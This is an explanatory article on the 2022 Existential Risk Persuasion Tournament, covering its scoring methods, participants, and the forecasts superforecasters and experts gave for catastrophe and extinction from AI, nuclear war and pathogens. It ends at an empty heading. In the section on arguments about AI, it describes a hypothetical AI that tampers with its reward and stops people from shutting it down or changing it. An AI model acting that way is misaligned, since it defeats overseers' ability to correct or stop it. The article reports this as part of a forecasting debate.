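# The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: how superforecasters and experts split on catastrophe and extinction by 2100

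## How the tournament produced its estimates

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance that humanity would die out by then. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, gave median estimates of 9% and 1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that develops forecasting methods, ran the tournament from June to October 2022 and reported the results in July 2023. Ezra Karger, an economist and research director at FRI, traces the project to 2021 in Rodriguez and Harris's podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, a book with a table of his own estimates of the risks to humanity,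 and the COVID-19 pandemic had made one of those risks vivid. Many people cited the table, though it recorded one person's judgement. Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock looked for a survey of one large group that covered all these risks, and found none.

According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also plans to test its methods by comparing participants' accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050. It wants to see whether people who forecast well over two years also do well over thirty.

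### Why nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in the usual way

Superforecasters earned their name by forecasting events in the near future. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the main tournament in which they did so, which IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The questions generally looked more than a month but less than a year ahead, and the organisers picked ones to which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers, won, and its most accurate members became the first superforecasters. They showed real skill, but on questions with shorter horizons and less extreme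 probabilities than the main questions of the XPT, which looked decades ahead and drew many answers of fractions of a percent.

Forecasts of near-term events are easy to score, usually with the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. (The IARPA tournament used the original version, which doubles the number for a yes-or-no question.) Lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q.

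None of this helps with questions about extinction by 2100. Participants would wait 78 years for their score, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to pay or be paid. A forecaster who cares only about the money should therefore report 0%, since they can be paid only if extinction doesn't happen. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between such small probabilities. Someone who believes 0.1% and reports 1% worsens their expected score by only 0.009², or 0.000081. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), the designers' plan for tournaments of this kind, lists ten problems to solve, including how to choose a scoring rule that rewards fine distinctions between tiny probabilities.

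### Who took part

The XPT had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate; the other 15 studied existential risk in general.

FRI recruited some of the experts through a public call in spring 2022 on an online forum of the effective altruism movement. Members of the movement try to work out how to do the most good, and often conclude that existential risk deserves priority. The call asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks, offered $2,000 to $10,000 depending on engagement and accuracy, and welcomed people who had studied the subject informally. FRI also approached organisations that work on existential risk. It received more than 500 expressions of interest, according to a quotation from the report's 2025 journal version in *Deep Analysis*, a machine-written and unverified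 comparison of the two versions. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements.

These channels affected who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. FRI cautions that the experts do not represent their fields, and they were not necessarily the leading experts either. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, writes in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that he met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants. He doubted that the organisers had the money or prestige to attract the very best experts.

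### Four stages

All participants had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions about topics such as spending on the largest AI experiment. The tournament had 59 questions in all, and FRI asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 that it had assigned to them.

In the first stage, participants worked alone and gave their forecasts before seeing anyone else's. FRI could then measure later changes against these independent forecasts.

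FRI then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams. The expert teams mixed people from all the fields, so a specialist in AI might share a team with a specialist in climate. Members read one another's forecasts, discussed them and revised their own.

In the third stage, FRI merged the teams. Experts and superforecasters had to answer each other directly, and everyone could update their forecasts again. In the fourth, each team reviewed other teams' forecasts, and members could revise their own once more. McCluskey recalls that the teams spent much of this stage writing wikis explaining their reasoning and then reading other teams' wikis.

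At every stage, FRI asked participants to give written reasons for their numbers, and Karger puts the resulting text at more than five million words. The debate lasted nearly three months.

Some questions received many more forecasts than others. McCluskey gives counts for two of them, taken from FRI's report. The question on extinction from AI, which was compulsory, received forecasts from 88 superforecasters, 27 AI experts and 44 other experts. The question on the computing power of the largest AI experiment, which was optional for most participants, received forecasts from 33 superforecasters, 2 AI experts and 5 other experts. With only two AI experts answering, the "median domain expert" forecast on that question is the midpoint between their two forecasts.

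### Thresholds and medians

Karger complains that before the XPT, a phrase such as "AI risk" could mean anything from annoyance to extinction, so two people might give different numbers without disagreeing. FRI spent about six months on definitions. The XPT defines a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of humans die within five years. Extinction includes any fall in the world population below 5,000, so forecasters don't have to argue about whether a few survivors would rule it out.

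Both definitions can be checked by counting people, which is their great merit. Ord's broader notion of existential catastrophe also includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, which counting can't establish. But the threshold for a catastrophe is very high. With 8 billion people alive, more than 800 million would have to die within five years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock open their plan with a great-power war that kills 600 million, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War, and even that war would not qualify. A future in which billions live on but permanently lose control of their affairs, whether to machines or to a dictatorship, would not qualify either.

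FRI summarises each group by its median, the middle forecast, which a single extreme answer barely affects. During the tournament, for example, McCluskey raised the forecast for extinction by non-human causes from 0.01% to 2% after another participant pointed out that an alien invasion would count. If 88 people in a group of 89 said 0.004%, close to the actual median, and one said 2%, the mean would be about 0.026%, more than six times what nearly everyone in the group believed, but the median would still be 0.004%.

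A median can also hide a minority who gave much higher estimates. If 40 of 89 forecasters said 20% and the other 49 said 0.1%, the median would be 0.1% and the mean about 9%. Anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention would want to know about the 40 high estimates.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

For questions that resolve by 2030, FRI used what McCluskey calls a fairly standard scoring rule. For later questions, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for how well they predict other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Organizers recruit people with strong track records, split them into independent groups, and reward each person based on the squared distance between that person's answer and the other group's median. According to McCluskey, the XPT compared each forecaster's answer with the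 median of participants the forecaster had not interacted with.

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting another group's opinion, even if that opinion is wrong. In an invented example, Ruth, Ivan and Mei estimate the chance that a pandemic kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100. Ruth says 2%, Ivan 5% and Mei 10%. A separate group's median estimate is 2%. Each forecaster's penalty is the squared difference from that median, in percentage points, so Ruth's is 0, Ivan's is 9 and Mei's is 64. Ruth wins the prize, and the organisers can pay it the next day instead of waiting until 2100. Ruth would still win if Mei had spent twenty years in a virology laboratory and 10% were the better estimate. Mei would have earned more by guessing the other group's opinion and answering 2%, but the organisers would then have lost their one informed answer.

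Karger and colleagues recognised this danger and tried to specify when the method is safe. In their model, three forecasters estimate pandemic deaths over the next century and win a prize only if all three agree. They can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Agreement on any of these answers is stable, because a forecaster who changes answer alone loses the prize. Two assumptions rule out the low-effort outcomes. The first is that one forecaster works hard regardless, and the others know it. The second is that everyone expects people who work hard to reach the same answer. The others can then match the hard worker only by doing the work themselves. The second assumption looks doubtful for the XPT, where experts' and superforecasters' extinction estimates still differed by a factor of six after four months of work.

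They propose large teams as the remedy for private knowledge such as Mei's. Suppose each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of coming across the same fact. The chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so using the fact is the better strategy. This argument is persuasive for their example, an article in an obscure language, but less so for a feel for the subject that takes a career to acquire.

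Karger and colleagues tested the method by randomly assigning forecasters to reciprocal scoring, ordinary accuracy scoring or a control group with neither incentive. The two scored groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. The researchers then had superforecasters use reciprocal scoring to rank 13 US government policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths. But measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers, so the experiment cannot show that agreement tracks the truth across most of a century. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge this limit. They call measured accuracy the gold standard and intersubjective accuracy, meaning skill at predicting other participants' forecasts, the silver standard. They would trust the latter only where it demonstrably reduces noise or bias or predicts real outcomes.

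Their plan also partly addressed this problem by asking forecasters each long-range question twice, once for their own belief and once for their prediction of what others would say. Mei could then honestly answer 10% to the first and 2% to the second, although only the second answer could earn a reward soon. This matters because FRI treats high intersubjective accuracy, or skill at predicting others' answers, as a possible early sign of a reliable forecaster, and XPT forecasters with higher intersubjective accuracy tended to give lower estimates of risk.

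McCluskey thought the rule gave people a reason for groupthink and may have discouraged them from using evidence that is hard to put into words. But he also thought the payments were too small to override either a sincere wish to be accurate or dogmatism. It is not known how participants weighed these motives.

FRI added bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive rationales and predicted others' forecasts well. The argument for rewarding rationales is that a probability alone convinces few people, and officials who must act on a forecast want to know the mechanism behind it. McCluskey gave the bonuses little attention.

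### Dropout, missing questions and outside review

The tournament started with 169 people, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Some online summaries swap these two totals, but the swapped figures don't match the dropout rates.) Of these, 111 people completed all four stages, 72 superforecasters and 39 experts. The dropout rate was 19% among superforecasters and 51% among experts, or 34% overall. FRI kept the dropouts' forecasts in the analyses where they were relevant, so the headline medians include more than the finishers' forecasts. But the mix of people in the discussion changed. The two groups were nearly equal in size at the start, and among those who stayed to the end there were almost two superforecasters for every expert.

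Another flaw, according to Karger, was that the tournament had 45 shorter-run questions. Too few people gave both an early and a late answer to any one of them for FRI to measure whether the groups had moved closer on those questions.

FRI moved the questions on pathogen risk from the main tournament to side surveys because its funders feared that a detailed public discussion of how a pathogen might kill a large share of humanity would help someone build one (an information hazard). The precaution was reasonable, but these estimates did not go through the same rounds of team argument as the ones for AI or nuclear war.

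In 2024 The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research papers, released two anonymous reviews of the XPT report, *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (dated 29 July) and *Evaluation 2 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (dated 1 August). According to The Unjournal's summary of the reviews, quoted in *Deep Analysis*, the confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly, the report included no estimates of dependence and no statistical inference, and the method of combining forecasts was inappropriate.

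The complaint about the intervals is sound, at least if one reads them as a range for the risk itself. FRI produced them by bootstrapping, drawing many new samples from the existing forecasts and measuring how much the median shifted. They estimate where the median forecast of similar participants would fall. They leave out each forecaster's own uncertainty and cannot correct for who signed up. Dependence between forecasts presumably matters most in the later stages, since people who have read each other's reasons for weeks no longer give independent answers.

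According to the summary, participants also lacked training, although the call for participants had promised a training module, and dropouts may have biased the results. Another concern is anchoring, where seeing a number before answering pulls people's estimates towards it. FRI showed participants earlier estimates of each risk, and for AI, four of the seven listed estimates were 5%.

The authors gave The Unjournal no written reply. The 2025 journal version addresses some of the same points, though the journal's own referees may have asked for the changes. It includes a replication package and compares the XPT with the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds without knowing who said what. XPT participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage. The authors now write that people find it easier to change their minds in private, and that the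 decision to let names show "may have been a mistake".

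## The estimates in total and by source of risk

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The figures for superforecasters and AI experts come from Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). The nuclear experts' figures come from an FRI post on nuclear risk, and the biorisk experts' figures come from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* by Bridget Williams.

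| Source of risk | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: domain experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Non-anthropogenic causes | 0.05% | – | 0.0043% | – |
| Total, asked separately | 9.05% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

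Non-anthropogenic causes are natural events such as asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions, excluding natural diseases, which have their own row. The expert cells are blank because none of FRI's expert groups specialised in such events.

The expert columns cover different people in each row. For AI, 30 AI specialists answered the catastrophe question and 29 answered the extinction question. Thirteen nuclear specialists answered on nuclear war, and only seven biorisk specialists answered on pathogens. The totals of 20% and 6% come from all the experts together, so they include nuclear specialists' views on AI and climate specialists' views on pandemics. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Karger at one point gives 6% and 1% as the two groups' estimates of extinction from AI, but those are the totals for all causes. The AI figures are 3% and 0.38%.

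### AI and nuclear war

Both groups ranked AI as the greatest extinction risk. Superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to wipe out humanity, and the AI experts' estimate of 3% was the highest expert figure for any single source. For catastrophe, though, superforecasters ranked nuclear war first, at nearly twice the risk from AI.

The order changes because superforecasters expected a nuclear catastrophe to leave survivors. Dividing their median for extinction by their median for catastrophe shows roughly how often they thought a catastrophe would end in extinction, which was about 2% of the time for nuclear war and 18% for AI. The experts' figures give about 7% and 25%. These percentages are rough because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Several teams pointed out that a nuclear war between great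 powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody would target the Arctic tundra or a remote Pacific island. A hostile AI could in principle keep looking for survivors, though some teams doubted it would have any reason to.

The experts' estimate of the risk from nuclear war was twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and seven times theirs for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups disagreed less about whether a war would happen than about nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. Their similar forecasts on another question support this reading. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030, and nuclear experts gave 4.5%, although only four of the experts answered. Some forecasters thought a nuclear exchange between India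 and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. One team said that most research on the subject came from people who had campaigned for arms control, but couldn't tell whether the campaigning had led to the frightening models or the other way round.

Forecasters had little historical evidence for estimating nuclear risk. No nuclear catastrophe in the XPT's sense has ever happened, so many started from a base rate of zero. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. Some applied the rule of three, a statistical shortcut by which the annual risk of an event that hasn't occurred in n years is probably below 3/n. With 77 years, that gives a ceiling of 3.9% a year, which compounds to about 95% by 2100 and so rules out almost nothing. Forecasters who looked instead at near misses, such as the Cuban missile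 crisis, had to decide which incidents counted and how close each had come to war.

The ratio between the two groups' forecasts for AI was much larger over shorter periods. For extinction by 2030, superforecasters gave 0.0001%, or one in a million, and AI experts gave 0.02%, 200 times as much. The estimates for 2050 were 0.03% and 1.1%, a ratio of 37, and for 2100 the ratio was eight. For catastrophe, superforecasters gave 0.01% and experts 0.35% by 2030, and 0.73% and 5% by 2050. The groups therefore disagreed partly about timing. Superforecasters placed more than nine-tenths of this century's extinction risk from AI after 2050, while AI experts placed less than two-thirds of it there.

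Experts also gave nuclear war a higher probability than AI of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Nuclear specialists put it at 1%, nearly three times the AI specialists' estimate for AI.

### Pathogens

The largest relative gap in the table is for extinction from engineered pathogens, where the biorisk experts' median is 100 times the superforecasters'. AI has the largest gap in percentage points, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) single it out in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

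The experts' median of 1% comes from only seven biorisk experts who completed the survey after the tournament, half of the 14 who had completed the earlier one. By comparison, 73 superforecasters completed the later survey. (FRI's counts of biorisk and nuclear specialists on these questions are slightly higher than in its breakdown of the 80 experts.) The median of seven answers is the fourth-highest, so two or three more replies could have moved it a long way.

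The main tournament included a milder question, which teams could debate, about whether a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, within a five-year period. Experts gave a 10.25% chance of an engineered pathogen doing this by 2100, and superforecasters gave 4%, a ratio of about 2.5. The ratio rises to nearly four at the 10% threshold and to 100 for extinction. As with nuclear war, the groups disagreed more as the outcome got worse.

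Catastrophe from natural pathogens is the only risk in the table that superforecasters rated higher than experts did, at 1% against 0.85%. On the question about milder pandemics, the experts' estimate was again higher, at 8.14% against 3.63%. Both figures are well below the 20% to 24% chance by 2100 implied by the historical rate of such pandemics, which teams most often put at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. Most forecasters adjusted downwards for vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance. One team added that many of the worst epidemics struck when an existing disease reached people with no immunity to it, as smallpox did in the Americas, and that in a world this connected, a comparable death toll would require a new disease.

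The biorisk experts' answers about how a disaster might start do not obviously fit their high estimate for extinction. They expected 0.5 laboratory escapes killing more than 1,000 people by 2050, fewer than the superforecasters' 0.68. (The numbers can be fractional because an outbreak with a 30% chance of having come from a laboratory counts as 0.3.) They expected more bioweapon attacks killing over 1,000 people, 3.4 against 2. But for attacks killing more than 100,000, their median was zero for both states and other attackers, while superforecasters expected 0.15 by states and 0.038 by others. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes, or that the experts may have had in mind a route the questions didn't cover, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. The dates may also matter, since the questions about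 attacks stop at 2050 and the extinction question runs to 2100.

Williams also reports that every group, including domain experts, considered biological risk the smallest of the three human-made dangers. The domain experts' extinction estimates contradict this, since biorisk specialists put the risk from engineered pathogens at 1% and nuclear specialists put the risk from nuclear war at 0.55%.

Ord, whose table of estimates helped prompt the tournament, ranked these risks differently from the superforecasters. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2120 at 3.3% from engineered pathogens and 0.1% from nuclear war. Superforecasters thought extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens. Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratio between nuclear war and non-anthropogenic causes. Hadshar writes that they also agree on how these compare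 with AI, but Ord's 10% for AI is 100 times the nuclear figure, while the superforecasters' ratio is five. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe is broader than extinction, which may explain some of the difference.

### Why the sources do not add up to the total

The superforecasters' estimates for five sources of catastrophe add up to 7.98%, but their stated total is 9.05%. Their estimates for five sources of extinction add up to 0.47%, less than half their stated total of 1%.

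FRI asked about the total as a separate question, so the estimates for each source did not have to add up to it. Forecasters could also include dangers in the total that had no row of their own, such as climate change or a technology not yet invented. Even if each forecaster's own numbers added up, the medians might not. Suppose three people each think humanity has a 1% chance of extinction, but one attributes all of it to AI, another to nuclear war and the third to engineered pathogens. The median for each source is then zero, because two of the three people gave zero, while the median total is 1%.

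Overlap between the sources of risk would have the opposite effect, pushing the sum above the total. Several teams worried that an AI might start a nuclear war or design a pathogen, and a forecaster could count such a disaster under both headings but only once in the total. Among superforecasters, the omitted dangers and the way medians combine evidently had a larger effect than overlap.

The experts' estimates for the listed sources add up to 23.85% for catastrophe, above their total of 20%, and to 4.56% for extinction, below their total of 6%. The comparison is even less informative here because each row comes from different specialists, some of whom may rate their own subject as more dangerous than outsiders do. For extinction from nuclear war, nuclear specialists gave a median of 0.55%, compared with 0.19% from experts in other fields, though both groups gave 8% for catastrophe.

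Any figure for AI's share of the risk is therefore approximate. Superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction caused by AI is 38% of their stated total for extinction but 81% of the sum of their estimates for each source. For catastrophe, AI's share is similar by either measure, at 24% of the stated total and 27% of the sum.

### The range of individual forecasts

FRI published the individual forecasts, which differ far more than the group medians do. Superforecasters and experts of all kinds gave 163 forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100. The lowest nonzero forecast is about one in 100 billion, and the highest is about 92%. Even without the lowest and highest twentieth, the forecasts range from roughly one in a million to 37%.

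Seven people answered exactly zero, six of them superforecasters. On extinction from any cause, five of 157 answered zero, all superforecasters. Taken literally, a forecast of zero means certainty that the event will not happen, and under the ordinary rules of probability no later evidence could raise it. Some of these forecasters may have meant that, while others may have rounded down a number they considered negligible.

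The forecasts vary so widely that the choice of average has a large effect. Each forecast can be converted into the constant yearly risk that would produce it by 2100. Excluding forecasts of zero, the median yearly risk is about 0.013%. The arithmetic mean is about 0.12%, because the highest forecasts dominate it. The geometric mean, which in effect averages orders of magnitude, is about 0.0055%. The arithmetic mean is therefore 22 times the geometric mean, a bigger ratio than the widely discussed one between AI experts and superforecasters.

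The AI experts were no more united. Two of the 29 gave far lower numbers than the rest, whose forecasts were spread fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between one in a thousand and near certainty. Their median of 3% is the middle of that range rather than a consensus. Their forecasts for 2030 varied even more, spanning about ten orders of magnitude. Superforecasters' first forecasts of extinction from AI by 2030 ranged from zero to 21.9%.

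Hadshar also looks separately at the fifth of each group who best predicted other people's forecasts. The 16 superforecasters among them gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100. There were only five AI experts, and their median was 0.24%, which is lower than the median for superforecasters as a whole. If intersubjective accuracy is a sign of good judgement about the distant future, these results favour the lower estimates. But superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than experts at predicting experts. They are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply know how their colleagues think.

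### Spending and the pace of science

The two groups still largely agreed about where extra resources should go. In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants to divide among the risks an additional $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on prevention. According to Hadshar, both groups gave AI the largest share on all three questions in both surveys, except that in the closing survey superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI.

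The exception makes sense because the $50 billion question is the only one that ignores existing spending. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, and they would spend more on it if nothing had yet been spent on either. They could still believe that the next dollar would do more good if spent on AI risk, which had received less money so far.

Low estimates can also justify a lot of spending. A catastrophe in the XPT's sense kills at least 800 million people at today's population, so even a 9.05% chance of one amounts to more than 72 million expected deaths. The post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* similarly concludes that, under several assumptions, forecasts as low as the XPT's justify quite high spending if there are cost-effective ways to reduce the risks.

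Other decisions depend on which group's estimates one uses. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, asks whether speeding up science does more good than harm. Faster science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also let terrorists engineer deadly viruses sooner. Clancy includes both effects in one economic model and takes his risk estimates from the XPT.

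If the worst outcome is a series of terrible pandemics that civilisation survives, faster science does more good than harm under both groups' forecasts. The new dangers would have to add about 0.15% a year to mortality to cancel out the benefits. Both groups' forecasts imply much less than that, although the experts' figure is 20 times the superforecasters'.

The loss from extinction includes everyone who might have lived later, which changes the calculation. After conversion to yearly risks, the experts' extinction forecasts are 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, anyone who accepts the experts' numbers and values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present-day welfare should not want science to go faster. The expected loss is the probability of extinction multiplied by the value of the future, so under the superforecasters' numbers that threshold rises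 140-fold, to at least 14,000 years. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' numbers. The XPT's case against faster science depends heavily on the seven biorisk experts who completed the closing survey.

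## Why months of argument did not close the gap

When participants made their last updates on 31 October 2022, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, nearly eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the tournament. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, although they could earn money by persuading others.

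### The arguments about AI

Each team summarised its members' reasons for high and low forecasts, and Hadshar collects the ones about AI. Forecasters with low estimates doubted that scaling up the methods of 2022 would lead to AGI. They expected the field to need at least one more fundamental breakthrough, and nobody can say when that will come. They also pointed to failed predictions of imminent AGI. One team thought attacks would slow AI down, since criminals, protesters or rival states could poison training data or sabotage server farms.

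Forecasters with high estimates pointed to GPT-3, a language model that could do simple arithmetic although nobody had programmed it to, and to newer systems that wrote code or made images. One of them argued that most machine-learning researchers ten years earlier would have thought such abilities very unlikely by 2022, and that anyone who now expected progress to stall would need great confidence in their own theory of intelligence.

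Even if AGI arrived, it would have to kill almost everyone to cause extinction as the XPT defined it. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples number about ten thousand, twice the XPT's threshold for extinction. Another compared remote communities to raccoons, which an AGI would have no reason to exterminate because they pose little or no threat. A hostile AI would also need chip factories, mines and robots before it could do without people, and several nuclear-armed states would presumably attack it while it was acquiring them.

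Those more worried about AI suggested that it could kill people with engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, self-replicating nanobots or technologies nobody has yet imagined. Their best reply to the objection that remote populations would survive was that an AI might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal corroding, or cool the planet to suit its servers, which would kill even isolated people. But an AI that can remake the atmosphere is far more powerful than one that can release a virus, so this reply can persuade only people who already expect AI to become that powerful. McCluskey, the superforecaster who wrote about the tournament on the forum LessWrong, guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful it would be.

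Teams also disagreed about whether an AI would have any reason to harm people. Some thought it would ignore humans, find them useful, or look for resources in space, where resources are far more plentiful. One team's AI expert described how an AI could harm people without malice. Developers train many AI systems by giving them a numerical reward for good performance. A capable system might find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it. People who noticed would want to switch the system off or change it, so the system could protect its reward only by stopping them.

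Forecasters also disagreed about how people would behave. Some expected governments to regulate AI and operators to keep it away from critical systems, while others thought handing control to AI would be too efficient to resist. Some took comfort in the growth of AI safety research, and others replied that AI was advancing faster. Nobody could settle any of these points by October 2022.

### Assuming that AGI arrives

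If superforecasters gave low estimates mainly because they expected AGI to come late or never, the gap should shrink once both groups assume that it comes. FRI's closing survey allows a rough test. Respondents estimated the risk of extinction assuming that AGI, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound transformation, had arisen by 2070. They then answered the same question for "transformative AI", defined as AI that brings a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak. The table gives the medians reported by Hadshar for the 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI experts who answered. The first row gives the same people's tournament forecasts.

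| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

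When forecasters assume AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate more than quadruples and the experts' triples. The ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' therefore falls only from about 9 to 6, which closes less than a fifth of the gap on a logarithmic scale. When they assume transformative AI instead, about half of the gap closes, but only because the experts' median is 3% rather than the 6% they gave under the AGI assumption. With 23 respondents, a few people could account for that difference.

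The survey's wording further weakens the comparison. As Hadshar quotes it, the survey asked for the probability of human extinction without specifying AI as the cause, so some respondents may have included nuclear war and pandemics. The answers for AGI, 1% and 6%, happen to equal the main tournament's medians for extinction from all causes.

Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive and how powerful it will be explains part of the gap. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.75% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and experts gave 25%. But even when both groups assumed that advanced AI existed, experts put the risk this century several times higher. The groups came closer when the deadline moved to 2200, because the superforecasters' estimates tripled and the experts' rose much less.

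### Anchors and wording

FRI showed both groups earlier estimates of AI risk, which clustered at 5%, not far from the experts' median of 3%. Critics suspected that these figures had anchored the experts but not the superforecasters. This is possible, but many AI experts already had an opinion, and some of the figures came from the community many of them belonged to. Anchors can also hold estimates down. One participant who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 22% thought that others had treated Toby Ord's 10% as the highest estimate a sensible person could give.

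A Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) survey gave more dramatic evidence by asking members of the public about human extinction in two formats. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, when they answered in odds. The two versions also gave different examples of familiar probabilities, which may have caused some of the difference. One reader of FRI's announcement proposed separating the effects of the format and the examples by showing people very small percentages, such as the lifetime risk of dying from lightning.

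An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the staff. The employee thought the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The critic accepted this but pointed out that an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be large. If the odds format lowered superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and experts' answers ten thousandfold, both groups would have been less affected than the public, but the XPT's numbers would still be badly wrong.

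The wording is a bigger problem for the absolute estimates than for the gap between the groups. Everyone answered in the same format, so the format can explain the gap only if it raised the experts' answers more than the superforecasters'. The employee's reasoning about superforecasters is consistent with that, but confirming it would require an experiment on both groups.

### Forecasts that nobody will check

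Karger and colleagues say that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents, who revise their probabilities by exactly as much as the evidence warrants. The result is odd because participants learned what a large group of thoughtful people on the other side believed, yet gave it very little weight. New arguments alone would not have brought Bayesian agents together. If everyone heard an argument that doubled the odds of extinction from AI, the experts' 3% would become 5.8% and the superforecasters' 0.38% would become 0.76%, so the ratio between them would hardly change.

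The paper's explanation is that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. It bases this on the strongest proponents of AI risk, who made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, where they would soon find out whether they were right. They also overestimated how high other participants' forecasts of long-range AI risk would be.

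Both observations also have innocent explanations. Someone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous after 2050 would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. A person whose friends and colleagues worry about AI may misjudge how common the worry is. The incentive also applies to sceptics, since a superforecaster who says 0.001% for 2100 is just as safe from embarrassment as an expert who says 50%. The pattern fits motivated reasoning among the most worried participants but does not establish it, and it does not explain why the superforecasters refused to change their forecasts.

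Participants with high scores for intersubjective accuracy, meaning they predicted others' forecasts well, saw less risk. This may be partly because overestimating others' forecasts lowers the score. Among the fifth of each group who predicted others best, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was less than three times the superforecasters', compared with nearly eight times in the full groups. For AI catastrophe, the best predictors' medians were 3% among experts and 1.82% among superforecasters, compared with 12% and 2.13% in the full groups.

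Reciprocal scoring may itself produce much of the apparent agreement among the best judges on both sides that the risk is low. People often assume that others think as they do. In a tournament where most estimates were low, someone with a low estimate who made that assumption would score well, and someone who believed 30% would score badly, even if neither had any special insight into other people or AI. The superforecasters' advantage came only from predicting one another. Hadshar cites some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also make accurate short-range forecasts, but it is unclear whether this extends to forecasts for 2100. The expert median also comes from only five people, too few to establish that the best judges agree.

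### Thin discussion

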